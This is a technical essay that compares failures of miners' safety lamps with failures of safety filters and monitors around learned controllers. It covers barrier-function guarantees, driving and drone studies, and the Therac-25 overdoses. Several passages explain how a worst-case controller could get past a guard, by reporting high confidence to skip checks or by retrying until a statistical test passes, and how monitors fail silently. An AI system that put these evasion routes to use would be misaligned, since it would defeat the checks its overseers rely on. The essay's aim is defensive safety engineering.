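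Managers still cared about air, and ventilation had improved, though probably more slowly than the workings had grown. In 1813 Buddle regarded about 7,000 cubic feet a minute as the most that a colliery could usefully have, but by 1829 he considered 18,000 necessary in one of his mines. In 1852 a parliamentary committee agreed with the South Shields men that reliance on the lamp had held ventilation back.

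No one can work out what share of the explosions began at a broken wire. The 1835 committee noted that some accidents had happened where miners used the lamp generally and carefully, and that nobody had survived to explain them. Buddle learned the cause of the 1818 explosion only because one man lived for a few hours and the torn lamp lay where the boy had died. Without a witness, a hole in a recovered lamp proves little, since the explosion may have made it. A draught may also drive flame through intact gauze without leaving a hole. Even those who outlived the blast had often seen nothing. Buddle estimated in 1813 that only a quarter of the victims of explosions died from the fire. Most of the others suffocated in afterdamp, the bad air that an explosion leaves behind, and many of them must have been a long way from where it started.

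### The Royal Commission of 1886

Better ventilation created a new problem for old lamps. In Davy's time the air in a mine seldom moved faster than 5 feet per second, but by the 1880s some British mines had currents of 30 to 35. Murray and Silvestre report that 60 per cent of the safety lamps used in Britain in 1868 were still Davys. A Royal Commission on Accidents in Mines, appointed in 1879, tested more than 250 lamps. According to the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*, many types failed in explosive currents faster than 1,000 feet per minute, or about 17 feet per second.

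For the daily check, the Commission's 1886 report called simple examination a very imperfect test of a lamp's safety and considered plunging the lamp into an explosive mixture insufficient too. It proposed a vertical metal cylinder with rings of gas burners near the bottom. The rising gas would draw in air between the burners, and an attendant could adjust the flow to keep the mixture uniform and highly explosive. He would then lower a lighted lamp into the mixture, not too quickly. A sound lamp would go out, while a faulty one would almost certainly ignite the gas around it.

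This is a functional test, which engineers now call a proof test. The attendant tests the lamp's protection where a failure does little harm, so he does not have to spot the defect or judge whether it matters. The test could reveal thinned wire or a badly fitting joint as well as a hole.

The Commission also found that some protections made faults harder to see. A bonnet made a lamp much safer in moving air, but a miner who received a locked lamp with a bonnet could not check that all its gauzes were there, or see what state they were in if gas caught fire inside. The Commission suggested cutting two slits in the bonnet and covering them with mica, a transparent mineral that would survive there because the bonnet never became very hot. Locks also kept the user from looking inside. The Commission preferred a lock made from a lead rivet, stamped with a mark that the lamp room could change every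 day, which would at least show whether anyone had opened the lamp.

A lamp whose gauze passed every check could still ignite the mine during a safety inspection because of the way officials searched for gas. They would lift the lamp into a cavity in the roof and watch the flame. The French engineer Jean-Baptiste Marsaut had shown that the upper part of the lamp could fill with gas too rich to burn. If the official then lowered the lamp quickly, fresh air diluted this gas to an explosive mixture while the wick was still alight. The explosion inside could push hot gas through the gauze too fast for the wire to cool it. The Commission confirmed this by experiment.

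### A harder test in America

In 1921 the US Bureau of Mines blamed several recent explosions in the Pennsylvania anthracite field on defective or wrongly assembled lamps. Ilsley (1921), in *Inspection and Assembly of Flame Safety Lamps at the Mine*, had no doubt about this cause. The explosions burned and killed people, but Ilsley thought they would have led to a terrible disaster in a region where the coal dust was also explosive. The Bureau may have been so confident because the explosions were small. A small explosion is more likely to leave survivors and a lamp to examine, while one fed by coal dust might have destroyed the evidence of the fault.

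Ilsley's phrase "defective or improperly assembled" covers both faulty parts and faulty assembly. Even if every gauze is perfect, a lamp is unsafe if someone leaves one out or seats it badly. Bonneted lamps were much safer than the older kind, but they had more parts and so more ways to go wrong. Ilsley therefore wanted mines to let only competent and conscientious men assemble them.

Nine years later, most mines that used flame lamps still checked them only by eye. Yant (1930), in *A New Flame Safety-Lamp Testing And Demonstration Apparatus*, wrote that this inspection was often perfunctory. The Bureau had designed a small box for testing lamps before they went underground. The box filled an unlit lamp with the mixture of methane and air that explodes most violently, then ignited the mixture. The test simulated a miner trying to relight a lamp that had gone out in gas, without first moving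 away from the gas.

Yant explains why this test is harder on a lamp than bringing a lit lamp into gas. When the wick is burning, methane builds up slowly inside the lamp and explodes weakly as soon as there is just enough to burn. Burnt gas from the wick also collects inside and dampens the flame, particularly near the top of the gauze. A lamp with a hole at the top may therefore pass the gentler test, but the burnt gas protects a miner only while his lamp stays lit. Hailwood's trial of a damaged gauze and the Royal Commission's cylinder both used a lit lamp, so both could have missed a hole that the Bureau's box would reveal.

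Testing individual lamps also doesn't help if the design is inadequate. In the early 1920s, an anthracite company asked the Bureau to approve some brass gauzes for a Davy lamp with a partial shield. *Why Not Scrap the Davy* (Paul and Hooker, 1923) describes trials of these gauzes and the lamps' own steel ones in gas moving at 400 to 1,000 feet per minute. The testers continued until each of the six gauzes had failed at least once. The gauzes were presumably undamaged, and even the most careful lamp man would have handed them out. Paul and Hooker concluded that the Davy lacked the necessary margin of safety and that companies should stop using it.

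### Protection between inspections

NMRS records that the colliers' booklet told each man to examine his lamp before work as anxiously as he would the rope that lowered him down the shaft. This was good advice, but a check before a shift cannot catch damage that happens during it. It would not have saved the four people at Wallsend in 1818, who needed protection that still worked after the gauze had burst.

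One answer was to add a second gauze. Davy recommended double lamps wherever men had to work for long in explosive mixtures or where he expected currents of air, and Burgess's experiments later supported the value of two gauzes. But the second gauze would not help if the same blow tore both.

Ventilation, unlike inspection, reduces how often a lamp's protection is needed. The Mines Regulation Act of 1860 required both. An authorised person had to examine and lock each safety lamp before use, and the owner had to supply enough air to keep the workings safe under ordinary conditions, whatever lamps the men carried.

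Some statistical evidence supports putting ventilation first. Murray and Silvestre compared the number of ventilation fans with accident deaths in France and Prussia in the late nineteenth century, and found that new fans were associated with fewer deaths from firedamp explosions. In the 1890s the death rate from these explosions fell almost to zero in several European countries. But lamps and explosives were also improving during those years, and Murray and Silvestre could find comparable figures only for ventilation, so they could not tell how much of the fall came from better lamps or from better inspection of them.

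## When does one hole void the whole guarantee?

Mine records were not enough to determine how much one hole in a lamp matters. For a guard around a learned controller, part of the question has an exact answer, because the guarantee is a mathematical statement and we can work out how a single exception affects it.

Ames and colleagues define safety as forward invariance, which means that every run starting in the safe set stays in it. If just one starting state out of 10,000 leads out of the set, the claim that the system is safe is false, just as it would be if half of them did. An engineer can make a weaker claim, such as "safe from every state except this one", but then has to prove that the system never enters the excepted state.

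It is hard to limit a guard's guarantee to only some of a controller's actions, because training guarantees little about what the controller will do. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that come with each way of building a controller from data. For model-free reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error without a model of the machine, it lists "none intrinsic". Any guarantee then has to come from the guard, and it has to cover whatever the controller might do.

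### A condition at every point of the edge

In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when a moving system stays inside a set, in a paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Nagumo required that from every point of the set, the direction of motion lead, as nearly as one likes, to another point of the set a moment later. If the equations of motion also allow only one path from each starting point, a system that starts in the set cannot leave it.

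A point in the interior has room in every direction, so only the edge needs checking. With the function h from the cart example, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, Ames and colleagues write the condition as

dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point where h = 0.

At the edge, the system may move inwards or along the edge but not outwards. In outline, the proof is that a path out of the set has to cross the edge, and h has to fall below zero as it does. If h cannot fall at any point on the edge, no path can leave the set.

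If one point of the edge is left unchecked, the argument no longer rules out a path through that point. If h does fall there, the guarantee is false, because a system that starts at that point leaves at once. Where the motion varies smoothly from place to place, h also falls at the neighbouring points. But software need not vary smoothly, so a guard can be wrong at a single isolated entry.

Ames and colleagues also require h to have a non-zero slope at the edge of the safe set. Suppose an engineer describes the cart's track by h = (1 − x)³ instead of 1 − x. The safe set is the same, because both functions are positive before the wall and zero at it. But the cube is flat at the wall, so dh/dt is zero there at any speed, and the check passes even if the cart drives through the wall.

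The cart's filter is stricter than Nagumo's condition requires because it limits the speed all along the track. That is why the gap 30 centimetres along the track voided the filter's proof but did not make the cart hit the wall. A gap at the end of the track can cause a crash. Suppose the controller always commands 1 metre per second, and the filter, with its constant of 2 per second, drops out for the last centimetre. The cart slows to 2 centimetres per second, reaches the gap after about 2.5 seconds, and hits the wall at full speed a hundredth of a second later.

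### The worst possible controller

Nagumo's condition applies to a given motion, but a guarded controller can choose its actions. In September 2026, Wan and colleagues proved what a guard must achieve for its guarantee to hold for every controller.

An action is viable if carrying it out respects the safety requirement and leaves the fallback able to take over. The guard has setwise soundness if every action it permits is viable.

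An action is bad if it is not viable. At any single step, the machine executes a proposal only if it is in the permitted set, so any bad proposal it executes must be in that set. The chance of executing a bad proposal at that step is therefore at most the chance that the set contains a bad action.

A controller with access to the machine's true state and the permitted set could propose a bad action whenever the set contains one, and the machine would execute it. This controller's chance of executing a bad proposal equals the chance that the permitted set contains at least one bad action, and that is the worst chance over all possible controllers.

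The worst case in this result does not depend on how many of the permitted actions are bad. One bad action among 10,000 gives the same worst case as 5,000. This is the theory's closest parallel to the saying about the broken wire, and the reason is much the same as in the lamp, where the flame reaches every opening.

The chance of a violation during a run is at most the sum of the risks at each step, plus the chance that the engineers' analysis of the fallback was wrong. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each with at most a one-in-a-million chance of an unsound set, and the analysis of the fallback has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance of a violation is then at most 0.0011, whatever the controller does. But if the guard has a definite hole in some state that the machine can reach, the chance of an unsound set in that state is 1. The bound for the run then rises to at least 1,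 so it no longer rules out any probability of a violation.

The guarantee assumes that the controller cannot bypass the guard. This requires that the controller have no way to the motors except through the guard. It also requires, less obviously, that the permitted set not depend on anything the controller supplies beyond what the guard has already observed. Wan and colleagues describe a guard that violates this second condition by waiving its check when the controller reports high confidence. A worst-case controller would always report high confidence and so never be checked. A guard may safely use the controller's suggestions to narrow a set it has already verified, because removing actions cannot make a sound set unsound.

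A partial bypass limits how far any guard can reduce the chance of a violation. If a controller can write directly to the motors in 1 per cent of steps, that chance is at least 1 per cent of the rate at which the controller picks bad actions, however good the guard is.

### Fifty tries against one test

Some guards judge each proposed action separately, using a statistical test with a small error rate. Wan and colleagues show that the error rate for one action can be a poor guide to the risk of the whole system if the controller is allowed to retry after a rejection.

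Let α be the chance that the test passes a bad action. (This α is an error rate and has nothing to do with the constant in the cart's filter.) In their example every available action is bad, the controller proposes one after another, and the machine executes the first that passes. The test rejects all of k proposals with probability (1 − α)^k, so the chance that a bad one gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^k.

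With α = 0.05, this probability is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. Even a controller that isn't adversarial routinely runs the same risk if its planner generates 50 candidate actions and takes one that passes.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. In the example they are, because the test of each action uses its own noisy measurement. If one bad sensor reading caused all the errors together, the chance would stay at 0.05 even after ten tries. If the errors never coincided, the chances would add up, to 0.5 for ten tries and to certainty at twenty. Real tests probably fall in between, since they tend to share some sensors and not others.

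The result also depends on the example having no good actions. Suppose instead that half the proposals are good and the test always passes those. Each try ends in a good action with probability 0.5 and a bad one with probability 0.025, and otherwise the controller tries again. Even with unlimited tries, the chance of ending with a bad action is 0.025/0.525, or just under 5 per cent. Retrying does the most harm when few good actions are left, which is also when the guard matters most.

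One remedy is a stricter test. An error rate of 0.001 per try keeps the total risk over 50 tries to at most 5 per cent, however the errors are related. Wan and colleagues prefer to have the guard compute the whole permitted set by a fixed calculation, which leaves only the state of the machine uncertain. But the risk of error can add up there too. If a state has 13 coordinates and the guard has a separate 95 per cent interval for each, the chance that all 13 intervals are right is only 51 per cent when their errors are independent.

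### One wrong entry in ten thousand

A shield's worst case can be far from its average. Suppose the shield is a table of 10,000 entries, each permitting or forbidding one action in one situation. All the entries are correct except one, which permits a fatal action.

Suppose a controller is equally likely to land on any entry at each step, regardless of the step before. The probability that it misses the bad entry for 1,000 steps is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905, so it has about a 9.5 per cent chance of landing there at least once. Over 10,000 steps, the chance is 63 per cent. A controller that drifts between neighbouring situations would be a little less likely to reach the bad entry in the same time, because its visits there would come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

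Suppose there is a reward behind the bad entry, twelve moves from the start. A controller that has learned where the reward is can get there in twelve steps on every run. Another controller, whose task lies at the far end of the building, may never come near the entry. The same table with the same error gives a risk of 9.5 per cent, 100 per cent or zero, depending on which controller uses it. Wan and colleagues' theorem gives 100 per cent because it takes the worst case over all controllers. Whether training drives controllers towards such entries has to be tested by experiment.

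An engineer who knows the controller well might reasonably prefer the figure for that controller, but that figure applies only until someone retrains the controller. A guard was attractive because nobody would have to repeat the safety argument for each new version. With even one known hole in the table, someone has to repeat it each time.

### The case for gradual loss

Wan and colleagues point out that a hole in the permitted set may not cause an accident. An action outside the viable set lacks a certificate, but it may do no harm, and a system may meet its safety requirement for reasons the certificate does not cover. They therefore claim that setwise soundness is necessary for a bound on bad proposals that holds for all controllers, but they do not claim that it is necessary for safety.

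If any departure from the assumptions meant that a guard had failed, as the strict view also implies, every guard in service would count as failed from the start. Every guarantee of this kind depends on a model of the machine, and no model is exact. Brakes respond late, sensors are noisy, and wheels slip. Engineers need a way to describe guards that are slightly wrong everywhere and still work.

In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), Xu, Tabuada and colleagues described a safety filter that pushes the system back if it leaves the safe set. The barrier function h is negative outside that set, and the filter's condition then forces h to rise. Under a small enough disturbance, the system stays in a slightly larger set, whose size increases with the disturbance.

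Past the line at x = 1, the filter's speed limit of 2(1 − x) is negative, so the filter orders the cart to reverse. Suppose the real speed can exceed the ordered speed by up to 0.1 metres per second. The cart can then creep at most 5 centimetres past the line, where the filter's order to reverse at 0.1 metres per second cancels the error. Doubling the error doubles the overshoot. An engineer who knows the maximum error can calculate the overshoot and draw the line that far in front of the real wall, so that the cart will not touch it.

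Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. Kolathaya and Ames developed filters that provide it in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018). *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the idea to humanoids.

The best evidence that this approach works outside simulation comes from a full-size truck. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated truck following a vehicle that braked hard. In simulation, an ordinary barrier filter kept the truck at a safe distance. Without the filter, the simulated truck broke the safety requirement by coming too close, but it stopped before hitting the vehicle.

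On the road, the ordinary filter consistently failed to keep the safe distance. The truck's engine and brakes responded late, and its acceleration differed from the commanded value by up to about 4 metres per second squared. At least one run without a robust filter ended in a collision. The team then designed a robust filter for errors of up to 4.5 and tested it with nine settings, three runs each. Five settings met the original requirement, and the other four missed it by 0.45 to 1.27 metres.

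The truck performed much better than the theory guaranteed. The theory only limited how far the truck could fall short of the safe distance, and that limit ranged from 3.8 to 253 metres across the nine settings. Alan and colleagues call the weakest of these guarantees "nearly meaningless". Two settings with limits of 7 and 202 metres behaved almost identically on the road, so a guard's guarantee can become much weaker with little change in how it behaves.

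The most cautious setting always left a margin of more than 20 metres, but the truck then followed at about 50 metres instead of the intended 25. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a different kind of filter, where robustness shrinks the certified safe set and makes the filter more restrictive.

Adding a margin for error does not always preserve the guarantee. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) built a filter on a model learned from data, with a margin large enough to cover nearly all the prediction errors they had measured. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the errors were small and the controller never violated its limits. In simulations of running robots, the errors were larger and the filter often could not find an action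 that satisfied its condition. It then had to relax the condition, and Kushwaha and Biron do not treat the result as certified.

More fundamentally, all these results assume an error of limited size, such as late braking, which rules out a missing check. If the cart's filter drops out near the wall, nothing pushes the cart back, and the error is whatever speed the motor can reach. The strict view applies better to a guard that fails completely in one place, because the theory of gradual loss only covers guards that are slightly wrong, even if they are wrong in many places.

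### A test: make the fault smaller

One way to tell the two kinds of layer apart is to assume the worst possible controller and gradually shrink the fault. The layer degrades gradually if the worst outcome shrinks towards nothing along with the fault, but fails at its weakest point if that outcome stays just as bad however small the fault becomes. The table applies this test to the earlier examples and a new one, a cart with mass. The cart can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared, and its filter correctly allows for the braking distance.

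| Guard | Fault | Worst outcome as the fault shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the light cart | Speed error of up to D everywhere | Overshoot of D/2, which shrinks to nothing |
| Filter on the light cart | No limit over the last stretch before the wall | Impact at full speed, however short the stretch |
| Filter on the cart with mass | No limit over the last stretch before the wall | Impact at about 6 cm per second for 1 mm, and 2 cm per second for 0.1 mm |
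| Test of each action, k tries | Error rate α | Risk of at most k × α, which shrinks to nothing |
| Shield table | One wrong entry | A certain accident, however large the rest of the table |

The two carts have the same gap in their filters, but it voids the whole guarantee for only one of them. The cart with mass cannot pick up much speed in a millimetre, so its inertia partly makes up for the gap. Similarly, a slightly wider opening in a lamp gauze still cools a flame and only lowers the speed of the fastest flame the gauze can stop. A permission gate for a software agent usually has no physical effect like these to limit the damage. If it wrongly allows one payment, the money is gone, unless another rule caps the amount.

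The test only covers small faults, and a layer that passes it may still give way suddenly under a larger one. Kolathaya and Ames give an example in which a quantity x must stay at or below 2 and changes at the rate −x + x²u. With the control u at zero, x falls by itself and the system is safe. But if a disturbance adds a steady 1 to u, a system that starts at x = 2 grows without limit. The same happens with any steady disturbance above 0.5, while a smaller one never pushes a safe system past 2. With a robust correction to the control, a disturbance of 1 moves the guaranteed limit only from 2 to 2.25. So engineers also have to know how large a fault can get before the damage stops being gradual, and whether a plausible fault could exceed that size.

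*A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) notes that certain safe systems become unsafe under every disturbance, however small. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (Livesay, 2025) gives the example of a point that circles the centre of a disc. At the edge, the point moves along the rim and never outwards, so Nagumo's condition holds, but with no margin, and the slightest steady push to one side makes the guarantee false.

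How much that matters depends on the push. If the disc has a radius of 1 metre and the point turns at one radian per second, a steady push of 1 centimetre per second in one direction never moves the point more than 2 centimetres outside. A push of the same size that turns with the point and always acts outwards moves it 1 centimetre further out every second. The test therefore has to include the worst disturbance as well as the worst controller.

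It also has to cover the whole time the machine will run. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) distinguishes systems whose tolerance for disturbance is the same everywhere from those in which it varies from state to state and can become arbitrarily small. In another of Livesay's examples, a point moves straight up at a speed of 1 inside the bowl-shaped region above the parabola y = x². Every position can withstand some sideways push for a while, but the farther out the point is, the less it can withstand. From the bottom of the bowl, a steady sideways push of 0.1 takes the point out of the region after 100 seconds, and a smaller push only delays the exit, with 0.01 taking 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A guard like this might be good enough for a ten-minute flight but useless on a machine that runs for months.

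## How can a guard layer lose a part and still look intact?

A damaged guard layer often still performs most of its functions, and those are mostly what an operator sees. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, calls a silent fault a "latent loss of protection". By the paper's standard, parts may fail, but a credible failure should not "silently preserve permission" for an operation that needs the missing protection. Guards around learned controllers can fail to meet this standard in many ways, and the cart illustrates the simplest.

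### A cart between two walls

Suppose the cart's track has a second wall at x = −1, so that it is 2 metres long and the cart starts in the middle. The filter now has a limit for each direction, with negative speeds to the left:

−2(1 + x) ≤ u ≤ 2(1 − x).

An engineer might delete the left-hand limit for a test and forget to restore it. If the controller never commands more than 1 metre per second, the missing limit matters only in the last half metre before the left wall, where 2(1 + x) is less than 1. On the other three-quarters of the track, the damaged filter passes the same commands as the intact one.

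The table compares two runs in which the controller commands 1 metre per second to the right for 1.5 seconds and then 1 metre per second to the left.

| Time (s) | Command (m/s) | Intact: position (m) | Intact: speed (m/s) | Damaged: position (m) | Damaged: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| 1.0 | +1.00 | 0.82 | +0.37 | 0.82 | +0.37 |
| 1.4 | +1.00 | 0.92 | +0.17 | 0.92 | +0.17 |
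| 2.0 | −1.00 | 0.43 | −1.00 | 0.43 | −1.00 |
| 2.9 | −1.00 | −0.47 | −1.00 | −0.47 | −1.00 |
| 3.0 | −1.00 | −0.56 | −0.87 | −0.57 | −1.00 |
| 3.2 | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.59 | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| 3.4 | −1.00 | −0.80 | −0.39 | −0.97 | −1.00 |

The logs from the intact and damaged filters are identical for the first 2.9 seconds. That includes a full second in which the damaged filter slows the cart in front of the right-hand wall, so anyone checking whether the filter was on would be reassured. The logs differ only once the cart comes within half a metre of the unguarded wall, and half a second later the cart hits it at full speed. Even those last lines look normal, because the cart does what the controller commands, as it does in the middle of the track. Only someone who knew what the intact filter would have done could spot the fault. If the log also listed the limits in force, the fault would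 be visible from the first line.

With a controller that respects the missing limit anyway, the two logs never part.

Much the same is true of larger machines. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) studies filters that enforce several limits at once on a machine with linear equations of motion. The filtered motion follows different linear laws in different regions, depending on which limits bind. Deleting a limit that does not bind leaves the filter's output unchanged, so the damage can show only where that limit would have bound.

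A constraint can also be missing because the software never added it. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) describes a filter for four-rotor drones that uses a separate constraint for each nearby obstacle. The filter's guarantee requires "timely inclusion of the relevant obstacle constraints". Until the software adds an obstacle, the filter treats the space it occupies as empty.

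### A monitor that intervened and detected nothing

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested what happens when a whole class of constraints is missing. In a driving simulator, they injected three kinds of fault into a rule-based planner's commands. The faults could make the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone, or lose too much time to finish within its time limit. None of these necessarily causes a collision. Tsai and Hariri ran each monitor 108 times, with the same traffic, layouts and faults.

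One monitor predicted the car's motion and checked only platform safety, meaning the distance to other vehicles, the time to a collision and the margin to the edge of the road. It detected none of the mission faults, and restricted-zone violations stayed at 0.31 per run, the same as with no monitor. Yet it triggered the fallback 2.76 times per run, so an operator would have thought it was working. A Simplex switch also left violations at 0.31, with 1.38 fallbacks per run.

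When Tsai and Hariri added the mission rules, the monitor's fault detection rate was 0.59, and violations fell to 0.15 per run. They also ran a small pilot, with 36 runs per method, using a learned controller (a pretrained neural network). The platform-only guard again detected nothing. Adding the mission rules raised the detection rate to 0.89. Violations were 0.17 per run with the mission rules and 0.22 with the platform-only guard, but there were too few runs to distinguish the two rates.

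The platform-only monitor never had the mission rules, but a monitor that had lost them through a bad update would behave the same way, and nobody could detect the loss from its interventions in traffic.

### When the solver runs out of time

A safety filter has to solve its optimisation problem in every cycle, and sometimes it gets no answer. There may be no permitted action, for instance when a drone with limited acceleration is already too close to two obstacles. Or the solver that searches for an answer may run out of time. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, point out that general-purpose solvers run until their numbers settle. This method sets no fixed limit on the number of steps and does not directly distinguish a failed search from a problem with no solution.

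The program still has to send something to the motors, and if it sends the controller's own command, the filter is fail-open. Suppose the cart's filter runs every hundredth of a second while the controller commands 1 metre per second. In the middle of the track, a missed cycle has no effect, because the filter would have passed the command anyway. Two centimetres from a wall, the cart moves a centimetre closer in one missed cycle and reaches the wall after two in a row. Until then, the operator sees at most a slight jerk, unless the program counts missed cycles and someone reads the count.

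A fallback does not by itself restore the safety guarantee. The quadrotor filter has one for cases without a solution, but it "does not extend the safety guarantee to those cases".

Autenrieb and colleagues' method finds the exact answer in at most 2n steps for a machine with n inputs, and determines whether an answer exists. An engineer can therefore work out in advance how long the calculation may take. The method handles only one safety constraint plus a limit on each input, so it does not cover a drone among several obstacles.

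### Late readings and missing ones

A guard can also calculate correctly from bad data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale information among the ways monitors fail, along with incomplete coverage, incorrect thresholds and interrupted service.

Suppose the cart's position reading arrives half a second late. At 1 metre per second, the reading lags half a metre behind the cart. The filter begins to slow the cart when the reading is half a metre from the wall, so the cart hits the wall at full speed just as the filter starts to act. With a delay of a tenth of a second, the filter starts to act when the cart is 40 centimetres from the wall instead of 50, and the cart still never touches it. If the delay grows slowly as the computer gets busier, the cart stays clear of the wall for a long time and then crashes.

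The operator sees a position that changes smoothly and looks plausible. If the log stores the late readings, it shows that the filter followed its rule exactly. If the controller uses the same sensor, it makes the same mistake as the guard, so comparing the two does not reveal the mistake.

*Latent Safety Filters* (2026) proves how severe this problem can be, using the example of a filter that works from a compressed summary of the machine's state. The summary omits a quantity on which safety depends. One run stays safe while another becomes increasingly dangerous, but both leave identical records of summaries and commands. No monitor that reads only those records can tell the runs apart, so someone would have to measure the missing quantity. The example is artificial, but the argument applies to any guard whose inputs omit something important to safety in the same way.

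### A heavier load and a slower clock

A new payload can make a guard wrong even though every part of it still works. The cart with mass can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and its filter permits only speeds from which it can stop in time. Half a metre from the wall, the filter permits up to 1 metre per second. If a load doubles the cart's mass, the same braking force slows it at half the rate. Even if the cart brakes fully from the permitted speed, it hits the wall at 0.71 metres per second.

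The sensor, the code and the brakes would all pass an inspection. The loaded cart may accelerate slowly, but if the controller brakes early and never needs more than half of the original braking, it stops the cart as well as before, and the fault doesn't show until the first hard stop.

A guard layer can also fail by checking too rarely, because the machine keeps moving between checks. Suppose the filter on the light cart sets the speed at each check and holds it until the next. With its constant of 2 per second, it keeps the cart off the walls as long as it checks at least every half second. If an overloaded computer drops from 100 checks a second to 10, the cart still stays off the walls, but at one check a second it can hit them.

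The longest safe interval between checks also depends on the constant. If someone raises it from 2 to 20 to let the cart work faster near the walls, that interval shrinks to a twentieth of a second. Ten checks a second are then too few, although either the higher constant or the drop to ten checks would have been harmless alone.

How much a guard misses between checks depends on how far the machine travels in that time. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulates small delivery drones that cruise at 20 metres per second, with a filter that acts once a second. Two drones flying in opposite directions therefore move 40 metres relative to each other between checks. The safety rule requires 100 metres of separation. If two such drones pass each other on parallel tracks and both checks show at least 100 metres, they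 can have been at most about 2 metres closer in between. If the rule required only 15 metres, a filter that measured only the separation at each check could record 20 metres before a head-on collision and 20 metres after it.

### A filter that overrode nearly everything

Zongo and Wei tested whether filtering helps when satellite navigation degrades. Their controller had learned from accurate positions to keep drones apart by slowing down, holding speed or speeding up. They ran it in an air traffic simulator with about 65 drones per run on crossing and merging routes, and counted a near mid-air collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres. The simulated interference could distort positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and speeds by up to 2 metres per second, always in the way that best hid the danger.

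Given an assumed maximum error, the filter worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the distorted readings. It then checked the controller's action against a barrier condition for that situation. If the action failed, the filter substituted the nearest action that passed. Zongo and Wei tried five assumed levels of error, with 100 runs for each configuration.

At every assumed level of error, filtering the actions made no statistically significant difference to near collisions. At the most cautious setting, the filter overrode up to 100 per cent of decisions when the real interference was low, yet the drones were no safer. The filter almost always found an action that met its condition, so a lack of such actions does not explain the result.

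Zongo and Wei blame the design of the filter rather than a broken part. Its hand-made condition covers one step ahead, while the controller had learned manoeuvres that take many steps, and an override partway through can spoil them. The result was very different when they gave the worst-case positions to the controller and let it choose the action. At a moderately cautious setting, near collisions fell from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02. With perfect navigation, however, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08.

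The study used one controller with only three possible actions, and Zongo and Wei do not claim that filtering actions is useless in general. Their result does undermine the use of override counts to check a filter's health. An operator who sees many overrides knows that the filter is running, but not that it prevents any collisions. A count of zero can mean that the controller chose only safe actions or that the filter has stopped working.

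### A fallback that no longer works

Like Auto GCAS, the filter in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) relies on a prediction of its fallback. It computes its safety margin along the predicted path of a backup controller. If the brakes wear, or somebody retunes the backup controller without updating the prediction model, the real margin shrinks while the computed one still looks adequate. The machine seldom needs its fallback in normal operation, so there is little sign of the problem, and it may first show in an emergency.

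A correct verdict is of little use without a working fallback. In the driving benchmark, the monitor with mission rules failed to save 30 runs. The fallback came on in all 30 but was not enough, often in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri found late or missing detection in only nine. Their fallback had not decayed, but it was a simple routine that kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, and many of the situations called for more.

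### A check that vanished on every 256th pass

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Its software was entirely handwritten rather than learned, but the machine had one of the best documented silent faults in any safety check. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

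Before a treatment, the operator could use a light and a mirror to position the patient. The machine then had to move its upper collimator, part of the equipment in the path of the beam, out of the "field-light" position used for this step. A software check was supposed to block the beam until the collimator had moved.

Leveson and Turner explain how the software could skip the collimator check. While the operator prepared the treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, and each pass added one to a variable. The software checked the collimator only when this variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check.

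In January 1987, the operator at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment. The software did not check the collimator, so it found no fault. It turned on the full beam with no target in place and no scanning to spread the beam.

The check worked on the other 255 passes. If the button is equally likely to be down on any pass, the chance that it is down on the unchecked one is about 0.4 per cent, and the collimator also has to be in the wrong place. A hospital could use the machine for a long time without seeing the interlock fail. The repair was a trivial change to the program, which now set the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding to it.

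An earlier repair had probably made matters worse by making people more confident in the machines. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch, modified the machines and claimed to have improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed striped red marks on her skin that December, the hospital did not believe the machine had overdosed her, because it had been fitted with the new safety devices. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration later thought the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident too, but nobody could establish this.

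Two fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas, came from a different bug, in the program's data-entry code. Leveson and Turner report that an older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug, but its independent protective circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, this protection blew fuses whenever new students practised on a Therac-20. For years nobody knew why, until a physicist heard about Tyler and traced the blown fuses to the bug.

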